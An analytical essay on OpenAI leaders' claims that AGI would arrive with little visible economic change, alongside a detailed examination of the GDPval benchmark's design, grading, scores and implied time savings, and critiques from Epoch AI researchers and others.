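# OpenAI's leaders on AI capabilities arriving faster than visible economic change

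## Altman's claim that AGI would arrive with little immediate change

Since 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has predicted that artificial general intelligence will come soon and that ordinary life will change surprisingly little when it does. These predictions are hard to reconcile, but other OpenAI leaders have since made similar statements. OpenAI has tried to measure its models' capabilities with GDPval, a test that compares AI with experienced professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. In 2026 the company began using the term "capability overhang" for the gap between what AI can do and what people get out of it.

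Most of the dispute depends on the meaning of a few terms. OpenAI's charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Superintelligence is AI much more capable than the best humans across most fields. Takeoff is the period in which AI progress speeds up because AI helps build better AI. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into ordinary use by firms, workers and institutions.

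### The statements, 2024 to 2026

Altman made the earliest of these statements in a 2024 conversation at Stanford University, which appears in Stanford eCorner's *The Subtle Dangers of AGI* (2024). Asked whether he feared cataclysmic or subtle dangers more, he chose the subtle ones. He said major technologies change things less than people think in the short term and more than they think in the long term. He worried that society might not work out a new social contract in time.

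By November 2024 the same idea sounded more like reassurance. On Harry Stebbings's podcast *20VC*, Altman imagined people five years later remarking that "the AGI moment came and went". According to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AGI would have 'whooshed by'*, he expected "surprisingly little" change in society and compared AGI with the Turing test, which a machine passes if people who converse with it cannot tell it from a human. He said that people five years earlier would have denied that computers could pass, and that not much happened when they did. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the charter defines AGI by paid work, and a machine can converse well enough to pass the test without being able to do work such as closing a company's books.

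A month later, at the *New York Times* DealBook Summit, Altman said that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and matter less at first. He also described a "long continuation" from AGI to superintelligence, and McKay's *OpenAI's Altman* reports that he placed the more dangerous challenges there. This moved the disruption to a milestone after AGI. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood it, and that the first AI agents, which carry out work on their own, might "join the workforce" that year (Fortune, 2025).

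In March 2025, Altman compared AGI with the transistor, which is cheap, plentiful and inside everything. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Ben Thompson asked him whether a website with a billion daily users or the best model would be worth more in five years. Altman chose the website because he expected AGI on its own to give no company much of an edge. Thompson then argued that mainframes had eliminated whole back offices because managers could impose them from the top, whereas personal computers needed a new generation of workers who used them by default. Altman's instinct was that AI would not follow the mainframe pattern. He thought it "seeps through the economy", slowly and then faster.

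The transistor changed the economy profoundly, so the comparison implies that AGI's effects would be large but delayed. It may mislead about the delay. A transistor is a component, useless until somebody designs a radio or a computer around it. A system that met the charter's definition would be closer to a worker, and could help fit itself into a firm.

In the autumn of 2025, Altman told the venture capital firm a16z that AGI would "go whooshing by" and that it "won't actually be the singularity", the supposed point at which machine intelligence overtakes humanity and progress becomes impossible to predict. He said, in remarks that appear in Windows Central's *Altman predicts AGI will reshape society before we're ready*, that people and societies had proved more adaptable than he had thought. Late that year, he said on the *Big Technology Podcast* that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" without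 changing the world much so far, and he proposed moving on to superintelligence. He suggested defining superintelligence as a system that does a better job than any person, even one assisted by AI, as US president, head of a major company or director of a very large laboratory. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* also quotes him saying "we never defined that" about AGI, although OpenAI's charter had defined it seven years earlier.

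Altman's dates for AGI still varied in 2026. In July he said on one podcast that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6, then OpenAI's new model, was near the threshold, according to Long Yue (龙玥), in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. On another podcast that month, he said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasted this with the futurist Ray Kurzweil's older prediction of an unmistakable break. Altman's version begins while people are still in control and daily life looks normal. As Quiroz-Gutierrez observed, almost any new capability could therefore count as a sign that the singularity has arrived, which makes it hard to say what evidence would show that it has not.

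On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to judge whether Astra qualified. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, adds that the company was not officially calling the model AGI. Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration of AGI, he answered that the term no longer had contractual consequences, a reference to OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, and that it was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The technology columnist M.G. Siegler (2026), in the mostly humorous column *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this as an admission that AGI had become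 a marketing term.

Within about nine months, then, OpenAI's two best-known leaders had placed AGI in the past, in the near future and in the present.

### Why the charter definition makes the claim puzzling

Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, put Brockman's remark next to the charter's wording, and the two are hard to reconcile. If a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work with little supervision, employers have a strong reason to use it wherever it costs less than they now pay. Output per hour should then rise, and hiring and wages in the affected jobs should change. If such a system exists and the economy looks much as before, the lack of change needs an explanation.

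Altman's preferred explanation separates capability from deployment. The charter defines AGI by what a system can do, regardless of how much work anyone has given it. The saving to the economy is roughly the share of paid work that AI can do, times the share of that work that firms hand over, times the fraction of its cost that AI saves. Suppose AI can do 60% of all paid work, firms hand over 5% of that, and the cost of the work they hand over falls by half. The saving is then 0.60 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 1.5% of the total cost of work, so AGI in the charter's sense could exist and most people would hardly notice.

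Now suppose that AI can do only 6% of paid work and firms use it for half of that work. The saving is 0.06 × 0.5 × 0.5, which is again 1.5%. In this case diffusion has been fast, but the effect is small because the models lack abilities that most jobs need. (All of these figures are invented.) Since both cases produce the same small effect, seeing little economic change does not favor Altman's explanation over the rival one. Choosing between them requires a measure of what AI can do that does not depend on how much firms use it.

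Altman gave both explanations in a March 2025 interview with Thompson. When Thompson asked whether OpenAI's releases had fallen short of expectations or people had absorbed the change, Altman answered "very much the last". But earlier in the interview, Thompson had asked whether the product or the model was holding up AI agents that write software, and Altman said "Model problem". When Thompson asked why AI had made no scientific breakthroughs, Altman replied that the models were not smart enough yet.

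The puzzle may also come from differing definitions of AGI. A second OpenAI page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, describes AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work or autonomy. Windows Central mentions a report of another definition, a system able to generate up to $100 billion in profit, which could hardly arrive unnoticed. Altman told Stratechery that the term had become "almost completely devalued", since some people use it to mean a share of economic value, others a system that makes no silly mistakes, and others one that can improve itself. OpenAI seems to have responded to this, as its new principles of April 2026 put less weight on AGI than the charter did, which heise noted in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). If what "whooshed by" was weaker than the charter's AGI, its quiet arrival needs no special explanation and is a poor guide to what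 would happen if the charter's AGI arrived.

### The argument of "The Gentle Singularity"

Altman's June 2025 blog essay *The Gentle Singularity* is the fullest statement of this view. He opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", then remarks that everything is much less strange than one would expect. Altman argues that AI is already very capable and is improving ever faster, but that people get used to each advance and exponential progress feels smooth to those living through it.

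Altman writes that OpenAI has built systems "smarter than people in many ways", and he describes several self-reinforcing loops. AI tools help researchers build better AI, which he calls a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". The money that AI earns pays for more data centers. Later, once people have built the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, those robots could mine, drive and run factories to make more robots and chips.

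His evidence that the research loop has already started is thin. He reports that scientists say they are two or three times more productive than before AI. The economist Robin Hanson asked whether their wages should then be two or three times higher too. Zvi Mowshowitz put Hanson's question to OpenAI's model o3-pro and summarized its answer in a long critique, *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. By that summary, contracts and institutions keep pay from adjusting quickly, employers keep part of the gain, and wages follow the revenue that workers can bargain over rather than their raw technical output. Pay might rise by perhaps 10%, and only after years.

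The reply is sound but limited. A laboratory on a fixed grant gets no more money when its scientists run twice as many experiments, and if every laboratory speeds up at once, an extra result may be worth less. Flat wages therefore do not refute the scientists, but they do not support them either. Nothing else in the essay does, since a worker's own estimate of time saved is weak evidence about finished research. The reply also becomes less convincing over time, because it explains one year of flat pay well but would not explain ten.

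Altman's second idea is that people soon get used to what AI can do. People who are amazed that it can write a beautiful paragraph soon wonder when it will write a novel, and people who are amazed that it can diagnose a disease soon want it to find a cure. "Wonders become routine, and then table stakes", he writes. Mowshowitz disagrees. He argues that most people on Earth are not used to AI at all, and that even he has not had time to learn what the latest models can do for him. In his view, the world looks normal because people are not using most of the new abilities.

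Altman's explanation, habit, can explain why people stop talking about a change, but not why the change would be missing from productivity figures, because people who use a tool all day and take it for granted still produce more with it. Non-use, the explanation given by his critic Mowshowitz, supports Altman's claim better because it can explain the missing productivity gains. Non-use is the same thing as slow diffusion.

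Altman's claim about smoothness is mathematical. He writes that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", and he is right if capability doubles at a steady rate. Suppose it doubles every year, and call today's level 1. The level was 1/32 five years ago and will be 32 five years from now. Capability grows by a factor of 32 in both periods, but in today's units the past five years added about 1 and the next five will add 31. Someone at any other date on the curve would find the same proportions.

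Whether the next 31 units feel gentle depends on how much capability AI needs for each job. Suppose the jobs in a group require levels between 1 and 32. If those levels are evenly spaced in doublings, AI becomes able to do another fifth of the jobs every year, which is a lot but steady. If they are evenly spaced in plain units, AI becomes able to do about 3% of the jobs in the first year and about 52% in the fifth. The capability curve is equally smooth in both cases, so its shape cannot show whether people will find the change manageable. The essay does not address how the requirements of real jobs are distributed.

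An exponential curve looks the same from every point only if its doubling time stays fixed, but in the same essay Altman expects progress to keep accelerating. He raises the possibility of fitting a decade of research into a year, or even a month. If an ordinary year of research yields one doubling, a decade of research done in one year would yield ten, a 1,024-fold increase, and that year would not resemble 2020 to 2025. According to *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026), Altman repeated in July 2026 that the curve has no single turning point, but added that humanity was in another decisive period, in which the curve could go in very different directions.

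Mowshowitz's main objection is that even if the takeoff has begun, the present quiet may be the "calm before the storm", because the world will become strange only once superintelligence is actually built. This seems right, and it weakens Altman's argument from the recent past. Altman asks readers to recall how wild something close to AGI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020, and how ordinary the years in between turned out to be. Those years are some evidence that people overestimate the short-run effects of AI that humans direct, at a pace that humans largely set. They are very little evidence about the effects of systems that can do everything better than the people who are supposed to adapt to them.

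In the same essay, Altman also predicts large changes. He expects "very hard parts like whole classes of jobs going away", and hopes that a much richer world will be able to consider policies it could not afford before. He writes that the 2030s are likely to be "wildly different from any time that has come before" in some important ways, but thinks people may still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz considers this a very low bar for continuity, since people in 1000 BCE did all of those things.

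### How the predictions look in late 2026

In the essay, Altman wrote that agents that do real cognitive work had already arrived in 2025, that systems that can figure out novel insights would likely arrive in 2026, and that robots that can do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027.

Agents did arrive, though saying they had "already" done so was generous, since only three months before the essay Altman had told Stratechery that nobody was yet doing agentic coding "for real". By September 2026 OpenAI was selling Astra as a model that fills in forms, updates customer records and works through spreadsheets using the same programs people use. Franzen gives OpenAI's figures for an offline part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of such computer use: Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Brockman argued that this skill removes a practical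 barrier to adoption, since companies no longer have to build a special connection between the AI and each program. Whether agents "joined the workforce" in 2025, as Altman had suggested they might, depends more on how widely they were adopted than on what they could do. In August 2026 he conceded that everyone had been too optimistic about timing, as Huxiu (虎嗅网) reported in *奥特曼最新采访* (2026).

The prediction about novel insights has held up best. Fried reports that Astra helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers. By the end of October, in an interview with Cheeky Pint (2026), *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, Altman was discussing OpenAI's internal experiments in solving hard mathematical problems such as Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In March 2025 he had said that the models were not smart enough to make their own discoveries.

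The essay's prediction about robots is for 2027, and its wording is loose enough that a modest machine might satisfy it. Long reports that in July 2026 Altman expected robots to have their "ChatGPT moment", when the general public takes them up, in two to three years, or around 2028 or 2029. This does not contradict the essay, because the first working robots could arrive before robots become popular.

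All three dated predictions concern what AI can do. The essay's economic predictions are much harder to check, because it gives no date for the job losses and places the great abundance in the 2030s. When the essay appeared, Ethan Mollick, a commentator on AI, called Altman's predictions very bold and very testable, a description that applies mainly to the ones about technology.

James Pethokoukis, who writes in favor of faster growth and technical progress, quoted Mollick's remark in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, a friendly but skeptical reading of the essay. He is sympathetic to the "gentle" thesis because important technologies have usually taken a while to move from the laboratory to the market and raise productivity. He also points out that Altman is not a disinterested observer. He thinks the essay's calm tone was partly a response to a recent warning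 of 20% unemployment from Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, and to a Pew survey that found only 17% of Americans viewed AI positively, against 56% of experts.

He doubted the timeline. In June 2025 he could find signs of a short one in chief executives' statements and in heavy investment in the sector, but not in broad economic data, business adoption, or financial and prediction markets. Slow diffusion would explain the economic data and the adoption figures. It explains the markets less well, because investors pay today for profits they expect years from now. If they had believed Altman's dates in 2025, prices could have moved at once, even if firms were going to take a long time to adopt the technology.

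## How GDPval was built and what it found

GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, was meant to measure what AI can do separately from how widely firms use it. In the paper *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues explain that the company did not rely on economic data because adoption rates and GDP figures lag behind what a technology can do. Electricity, airplanes and computers took years or decades to spread after their invention. Testing the models directly could show their capabilities sooner. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) quotes Tejal Patwardhan, the first author, calling the test "a key way for us to measure progress towards our goal of AGI".

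Slow diffusion is a premise of the historical argument, but GDPval's results could still have counted against the argument. If the models had failed nearly every task, their lack of ability would have been the simpler explanation for the absence of visible economic change.

### Choosing the occupations

The researchers began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, from real estate at 13.8% to information at 5.4%. From each sector they chose the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages, except for retail trade, which supplied only four, for a total of 44. The nine sectors produce about three quarters of US GDP, but people in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, or roughly a tenth of GDP.

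To decide which occupations were mostly digital, the researchers used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, label each task as manual or digital, and they weighted the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the weighted total.

The label was loose because the instructions to GPT-4o treated "digital" and "knowledge work" as the same thing. Registered nurses qualified with a score of 81%, and counter and rental clerks with 64%. For the clerks, GPT-4o classified advising customers on the care of merchandise as digital, but greeting customers and discussing what they want to rent as manual. Much of this "digital" work happens face to face, and GDPval tests only the part that produces a file, such as a nursing care plan.

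### From a work request to a grade

OpenAI recruited professionals with at least four years of experience in their occupation, and 14 on average, accepting about one applicant in ten. These experts wrote tasks based on their own work, each with a request, usually some reference files, and their own finished deliverable. Other experts reviewed each task about five times on average. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published five per occupation, and all the headline results come from these 220 tasks, called the "gold subset". The subset's tasks involve 26 of the 41 general work activities in O*NET, but only 208 of its 1,470 specific tasks.

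OpenAI's launch post, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), includes one of the tasks, in which an engineer works at a plant that builds cable-spooling trucks for underground mines. In the final test, workers reel a big spool of cable onto the truck and off again, twice. The test takes two people, one of whom turns the spool, and it is risky and clutters the work area. The engineer's manager wants a jig, a device to hold the spool, so that one person can run the test. A reference file gives the size of the drum and other design information. The engineer has to model the jig in 3D software and submit a PDF presentation with pictures of the design. The expert who wrote the task supplied such a design, including an exploded view of the parts.

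An AI model gets the same request and file and produces its own PDF. Graders from the same occupation then see the request, the file and the unlabeled deliverables, judge whether the AI's work is better than, as good as, or worse than the human's, and write down their reasons. A comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model tried each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model.

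This is a one-shot task, so the model gets all of it at the start and answers once. A real engineer could watch the test, ask the two workers what usually goes wrong and show the manager a sketch before finishing the design. Somebody had also decided beforehand that the solution would be a jig. The request leaves the stress, strength and cost calculations to separate tasks, so even a perfect answer would be one step in a longer project.

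Task writers also created scoring rubrics. EvalScope, a tool for running AI tests, reproduces part of the rubric for a spreadsheet task. The rubric gives two points for an Excel workbook with the right file name and five for overall formatting and style. Good presentation is part of professional work, but it can also make weak content look better than it is.

The experts often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues counted two graders as fully agreeing if they gave the same verdict, half agreeing if only one of them called a tie, and not agreeing at all if they picked opposite winners. Average agreement was 71%. Two graders who each picked a winner by coin flip would average 50% on this measure. Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work is easier to tell from a human's, so it must have been below 71% for some of the better ones. Random grading errors pull a model's score toward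 50%. Since every model in the original September 2025 study scored below 50%, these errors probably made the models look slightly better than they were.

The grading was not perfectly blind either. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Graders who recognized these habits could have favored or penalized the AI's work.

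### The 2025 results

The best model in the original study was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Graders judged its work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons, its win-or-tie rate. In a table on speed and cost, Patwardhan and colleagues give 39.0% for GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, and 12.5% for GPT-4o, released about a year earlier. The researchers' *GDPval* poster (2026) reports roughly 74% for the top model by the time of ICLR 2026, the machine-learning conference where OpenAI presented a revised paper.

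The win rates in the paper's cost table almost certainly include ties, although the paper defines them as the share of AI deliverables that graders rated better than the human one. The table's figures are almost the same as those in the chart of win-or-tie rates, which TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* gives as 38.8% for GPT-5 and 12.4% for GPT-4o. Readers of later results also have to check whether a figure includes ties, because the public leaderboard reports wins alone and wins plus ties separately, according to the research group Epoch AI.

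OpenAI's descriptions of the results are inconsistent in several places. In the original paper, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) wrote that models matched or beat the experts in "just over half the tasks", right after giving the figure as 47.6%. They corrected this to "just under half" in the ICLR version. In the launch post, OpenAI wrote both that performance "more than doubled" from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and that it "more than tripled in a year". Performance rose from 12.5% to 39.0%, a factor of 3.1, so "tripled" is the better description, though spring 2024 to summer 2025 is more than a year.

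The paper describes the rise in scores as roughly linear, whereas Altman's essay described progress as exponential. Both can be true, because a win-or-tie rate cannot go above 100% and would have to level off even if the underlying ability kept doubling.

The 47.6% rate is an average over tasks that experts chose because they could describe them fully in writing and judge the result from a file. It does not mean that AI could do 47.6% of the work in these occupations.

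Models did best on tasks that take a human up to two hours, and steadily worse as tasks got longer. The strongest models came close to parity in government, retail and wholesale trade, while every model scored low in some other sectors. Scores varied even more by file format. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude scored 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint files but only 14% on plain text, where GPT-5 scored 22%. The article suggests that good layout impressed the graders even when the content was no better. That may be part of the reason, but plain-text tasks also tend to come from different occupations, which could also explain some of the gap.

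When graders explained why they preferred the human's work, they mentioned factual errors in only about 2% to 3% of each model's deliverables. Those rates are minimums, because they exclude errors that no grader noticed. Graders more often cited failures to follow instructions, such as leaving out required content or using the wrong format. In the ICLR version, these failures add up to about 10% of deliverables for GPT-5 and 8.5% for Claude, against more than 20% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. The same paper says GPT-5 excelled at following instructions, although Claude did slightly better by this count.

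To find out how bad the failures were, OpenAI had other experts rate GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a human's. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", meaning usable but worse than the human's. About 29% were rated "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% rated "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so if these shares hold for all its losses, about 18% of its deliverables were unfit for use and nearly 2% were catastrophic.

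In the remaining 23% of ratings, the second expert thought GPT-5's work was better after all. Adding these to GPT-5's score would be wrong, because OpenAI reports no second review of the deliverables that had won.

Some of the gap between models and experts came from the way OpenAI ran the models. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. The researchers wrote a general prompt that told GPT-5 to turn its files into images and check them, and had it choose the best of four attempts. The squares disappeared, and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Raising the reasoning effort, which gives the model more time to think, added as much as 6.1 points. These gains modestly support OpenAI's view that people get less out of a model than it can deliver, but they were too small to bring GPT-5 level with the experts.

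### How much time the models would save

OpenAI says in its launch post that frontier models can complete GDPval tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper" than experts. For GPT-5, the speed figure comes from dividing the expert average of 404 minutes by the model's roughly 4.5 minutes, which gives about 90. Dividing the expert's cost of $361 by the model's cost of about 76 cents gives 474, so the cost figure in the post is lower than the paper's table supports. OpenAI adds that neither figure includes human oversight, further attempts or the work of fitting the result into a real workplace.

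The paper includes a more realistic calculation. An expert asks the model for a draft and reviews it. If the draft is good enough the expert uses it, and otherwise does the whole task by hand. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's time, R is the time for the review, w is the chance that the draft passes and H is the time the expert needs without AI. Reviews took 109 minutes on average. For GPT-5, with w at 0.39, the expected time is

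4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes.

The task takes 404 minutes without AI, so the expert works 1.12 times as fast with it and saves about 44 minutes. The table gives the results for all four OpenAI models in the cost analysis.

| Model | Win-or-tie rate | Speedup without review | Try once, then redo | Keep trying until a draft passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x |
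| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x |

With GPT-4o the expert loses time, because reviewing drafts that usually fail takes more time than the few good ones save. Using the model saves time only if M + R is less than w × H, so w has to exceed (4.5 + 109) / 404, or about 28%. If every draft passed but the expert still reviewed each one, the task would take 113.5 minutes and the speedup would be about 3.6 times. Better drafts cannot raise that limit and an instant model would barely change it, so a much larger speedup would require faster review or none.

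By OpenAI's own estimate, a firm that adopted GPT-5 for all these tasks in the summer of 2025 and checked all its output would have worked 12% faster, before accounting for staff training or changes to procedures. Slow adoption is not very puzzling when the gain is that small. The models have improved a great deal since then, and a pass rate of 74% with the same review time would give a speedup of about 1.9 times.

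Several of the assumptions favor the model. The formula leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. Trying GPT-5 once saves about $54 per task. If nearly 2% of drafts are catastrophic and reviewers miss one in ten of those (an invented rate), an average loss of about $30,000 per missed case would cancel the saving. Review may also be harder in practice, because the graders could compare the AI's work with a human deliverable, and an expert trying to avoid doing the task would not have one.

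The calculation also understates the time spent redoing failures, because it multiplies the average failure rate by the average task length, and the models fail more often on long tasks. Suppose half the tasks take 100 minutes and the models pass 50% of them, while the other half take 708 minutes and the models pass 28%. The averages are still 404 minutes and 39%, but redoing the failures takes an average of 280 minutes per task instead of 246, and the speedup falls from 1.12 to 1.03.

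Other assumptions lower the model's estimated speedup. The formula treats a failed draft as worthless, even though the experts found about half of GPT-5's losing deliverables usable. If a firm accepted every draft that the second group of experts did not rate bad or catastrophic, about 82% would pass and the speedup would be about 2.2 times, though quality would fall somewhat. The formula also assumes that human work needs no review. If a supervisor spent 109 minutes checking human work too, the speedup from trying GPT-5 once would rise to 1.2 times.

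The human time is uncertain because it comes from the experts' own estimates, which other experts checked. The cost analysis uses 404 minutes, but the paper's summary of the gold subset gives a mean of 9.49 hours, or 569 minutes. With the longer time, the speedup would be 1.24 times and the break-even rate about 20%. None of these changes brings the speedup close to 100 times.

The last column of the table describes an expert who keeps asking for new drafts until one passes. This method assumes every draft has the same chance of passing, so the expert could keep asking forever on a task the model cannot do. Patwardhan and colleagues think the method underrates the model, since a real expert would improve the prompt after each failure and get faster at reviewing.

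### Shorter prompts and other limits

In real work, people often have to find out what the task is. To test how a model handles this, the researchers shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts and struggled in particular to work out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the gold subset, so its scores are not comparable with the main results.

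This is some evidence for the rival explanation, that models lack abilities real jobs need. It would be stronger if human experts had also worked from the short prompts, because people do worse with vague instructions too. The human deliverables came from the people who wrote the tasks and knew the background. Graders considered 89% of the original prompts about as clear and detailed as real requests, which suggests that the full-length prompts didn't give the models unusual help.

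OpenAI acknowledged most of GDPval's other limits. The test excludes physical work and tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. It has only thirty tasks per occupation, which is too few to represent all the work in that occupation. In the ICLR version, the researchers warn that others could misuse the results to make "premature claims about job replacement", and say nobody should base hiring or firing decisions on them.

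The launch post gives the example of a lawyer who may have to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach. A GDPval task would start after that decision, with a request for the brief. If models are bad at the earlier work, their GDPval scores could keep rising while the lawyer's job stayed much the same.

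## What critics and later tests say about the expert-level claim

In September 2025 OpenAI said that the best models were approaching the quality of experts' work. In December it made a stronger claim in *Introducing GPT-5.2*, calling GPT-5.2 Thinking "our first model that performs at or above a human expert level". Its win-or-tie rate on GDPval was 70.9%, against 39% for GPT-5, and the more expensive Pro version reached 74%.

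The 70.9% figure is a share of comparisons, not the share of tasks on which the model works at expert level. The model might win every comparison on seven tasks out of ten and lose every one on the other three, in which case a firm could learn which tasks to hand over and stop checking them. But if the model wins about seven comparisons in ten on every task, the firm would have to check everything, and section two shows how much that reduces the saving.

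OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, has no GDPval score in its benchmark tables. The post does include other tests of professional work. On one of these, AutomationBench, Astra scored 41.4%, compared with 18.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On another, a set of internal data science tasks, Astra scored 40.9%. OpenAI may have left out GDPval because scores were getting too high to separate new models from old ones.

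OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, told Axios in September 2025 that people's jobs would consist of a different set of tasks, and that the economic value of AI came from its use "as a complement to workers". He expected workers to hand over what the models do well and spend the time on something more valuable, and he never read the scores as a forecast of mass replacement. His view can explain why high scores have not led to mass layoffs, but not why productivity growth would be missing.

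### Isolated tasks and whole jobs

Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval and two similar tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, written for Epoch AI. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects, mostly multimedia work such as animating a pair of earbuds. APEX-Agents covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and its makers hide the relevant files among unrelated ones.

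| Test | Tasks | Average human time | Information supplied | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 | 7 hours | Only what the task needs | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | 480 | 2 hours | Much more than the task needs | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 | 29 hours | Only what the task needs | 4% |

Brand and Burnham mainly object that a job is more than a collection of written tasks. All three tests separate the work from the company around it, including the policies, processes and strategy that an employee has to keep in mind. Brand and Burnham conclude that even a near-perfect score would not mean AI could take over an entire digital profession. In their view, workers would instead spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do with coding agents. They expect models that do well on these tests to be useful mainly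 "as assistants for performing isolated tasks".

That is close to Chatterji's view, so OpenAI's economist and its critics disagree less than the announcements suggest. The main problem is the phrase "human expert level", which makes people think of someone who can do the job, whereas OpenAI measured the quality of single deliverables. OpenAI did describe GDPval's tasks as "well-specified" in the GPT-5.2 announcement.

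A test of isolated tasks can still be informative about work. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) built a much cheaper set of tests from O*NET's task descriptions. They point out that GDPval covers 44 occupations, fewer than 5% of the 1,016 in O*NET. But their tests predicted GDPval's scores by occupation better than general tests of AI ability did, which suggests that GDPval measures something about each occupation's work that general tests don't. Wan and colleagues also judged GDPval's data better than theirs, because its tasks require tools, web searches and finished products.

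The same researchers used a language model to simulate workers doing their tasks with a chatbot, and examined what limited the estimated time savings. Apart from limits that any chatbot has, such as having no body, the main obstacles were privacy rules and proprietary systems, both of which GDPval leaves out. Only some of these obstacles support the rival explanation, that models lack abilities real jobs need. If a hospital's rules stop a model from opening a patient's record that it could summarize, the problem is diffusion, whereas a model that can't navigate the hospital's software lacks an ability.

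Brand and Burnham also object that one-shot tasks leave out the back-and-forth of real work. OpenAI conceded this when it launched the test, and promised more interactive versions.

The drop from 74% on GDPval to 30% on APEX-Agents can't be attributed to a messy office environment alone, because the two tests differ in many other ways. APEX-Agents refined its tasks to make them harder for models, and graded answers against a list of required facts instead of a human's work. It also gave the models 79 special tools. Brand and Burnham suspect many of these were clumsier than the ordinary software underneath.

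Better evidence comes from OpenAI's description of Astra. The company writes that earlier models sometimes treated a user's follow-up message as a new goal and lost track of the original request, while Astra keeps track of the task and asks focused questions when the answer could change the result. If so, earlier models lacked an ability that nearly every office job needs. GDPval, the test behind GPT-5.2's "expert level" claim, could not have detected this because it has no follow-up messages.

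### Ties, averages and rare errors

OpenAI's headline number counts a tie as a success. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 won 50% of comparisons and tied 21% at its highest reasoning setting, while the Pro version won 60% and tied 14%. Pro therefore leads by ten points on wins alone, but by only three when ties are included.

Counting ties also changes the score that would show equality with the experts. Suppose two equally good professionals compete and tie in a share t of comparisons. Each wins half of the rest, so each has a win-or-tie rate of

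(1 − t)/2 + t = (1 + t)/2

Because ties count toward the score, a model that wins as often as it loses scores 60.5% when 21% of comparisons are ties, and 57% when 14% are. The objection is therefore a reason not to treat every score above 50% as parity, but it does not overturn OpenAI's claim about GPT-5.2, which scored above the stricter threshold in both versions.

Brand and Burnham defend the combined figure because the human's work on some tasks leaves little room for improvement, so even a perfect model could not win every comparison. If an accountant's schedule is complete and correct, an equally correct one from the model deserves a tie, and the employer would be happy with either.

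They are less comfortable with how the graders reached their verdicts, and say it is unclear what OpenAI did to make the experts judge as paying customers would rather than on superficial features. They also found that about 5% of the public tasks require a forecast or analysis as of a date that has since passed, such as a report on the energy market in the first half of 2025, so a later model can look up what happened. This could have inflated later scores by five points at most, and probably by much less, so it cannot account for the rise from 39% to 71%.

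An average win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. Losing because of an ugly table counts the same as losing because the deliverable would get the client sued. Nearly 2% of GPT-5's deliverables were catastrophic, by the estimate in section two. A GDPval task takes a professional about a day. A worker who gave GPT-5 one every working day would therefore get four or five catastrophic drafts a year, and few employers would keep a person with that record, however good the rest of the work was.

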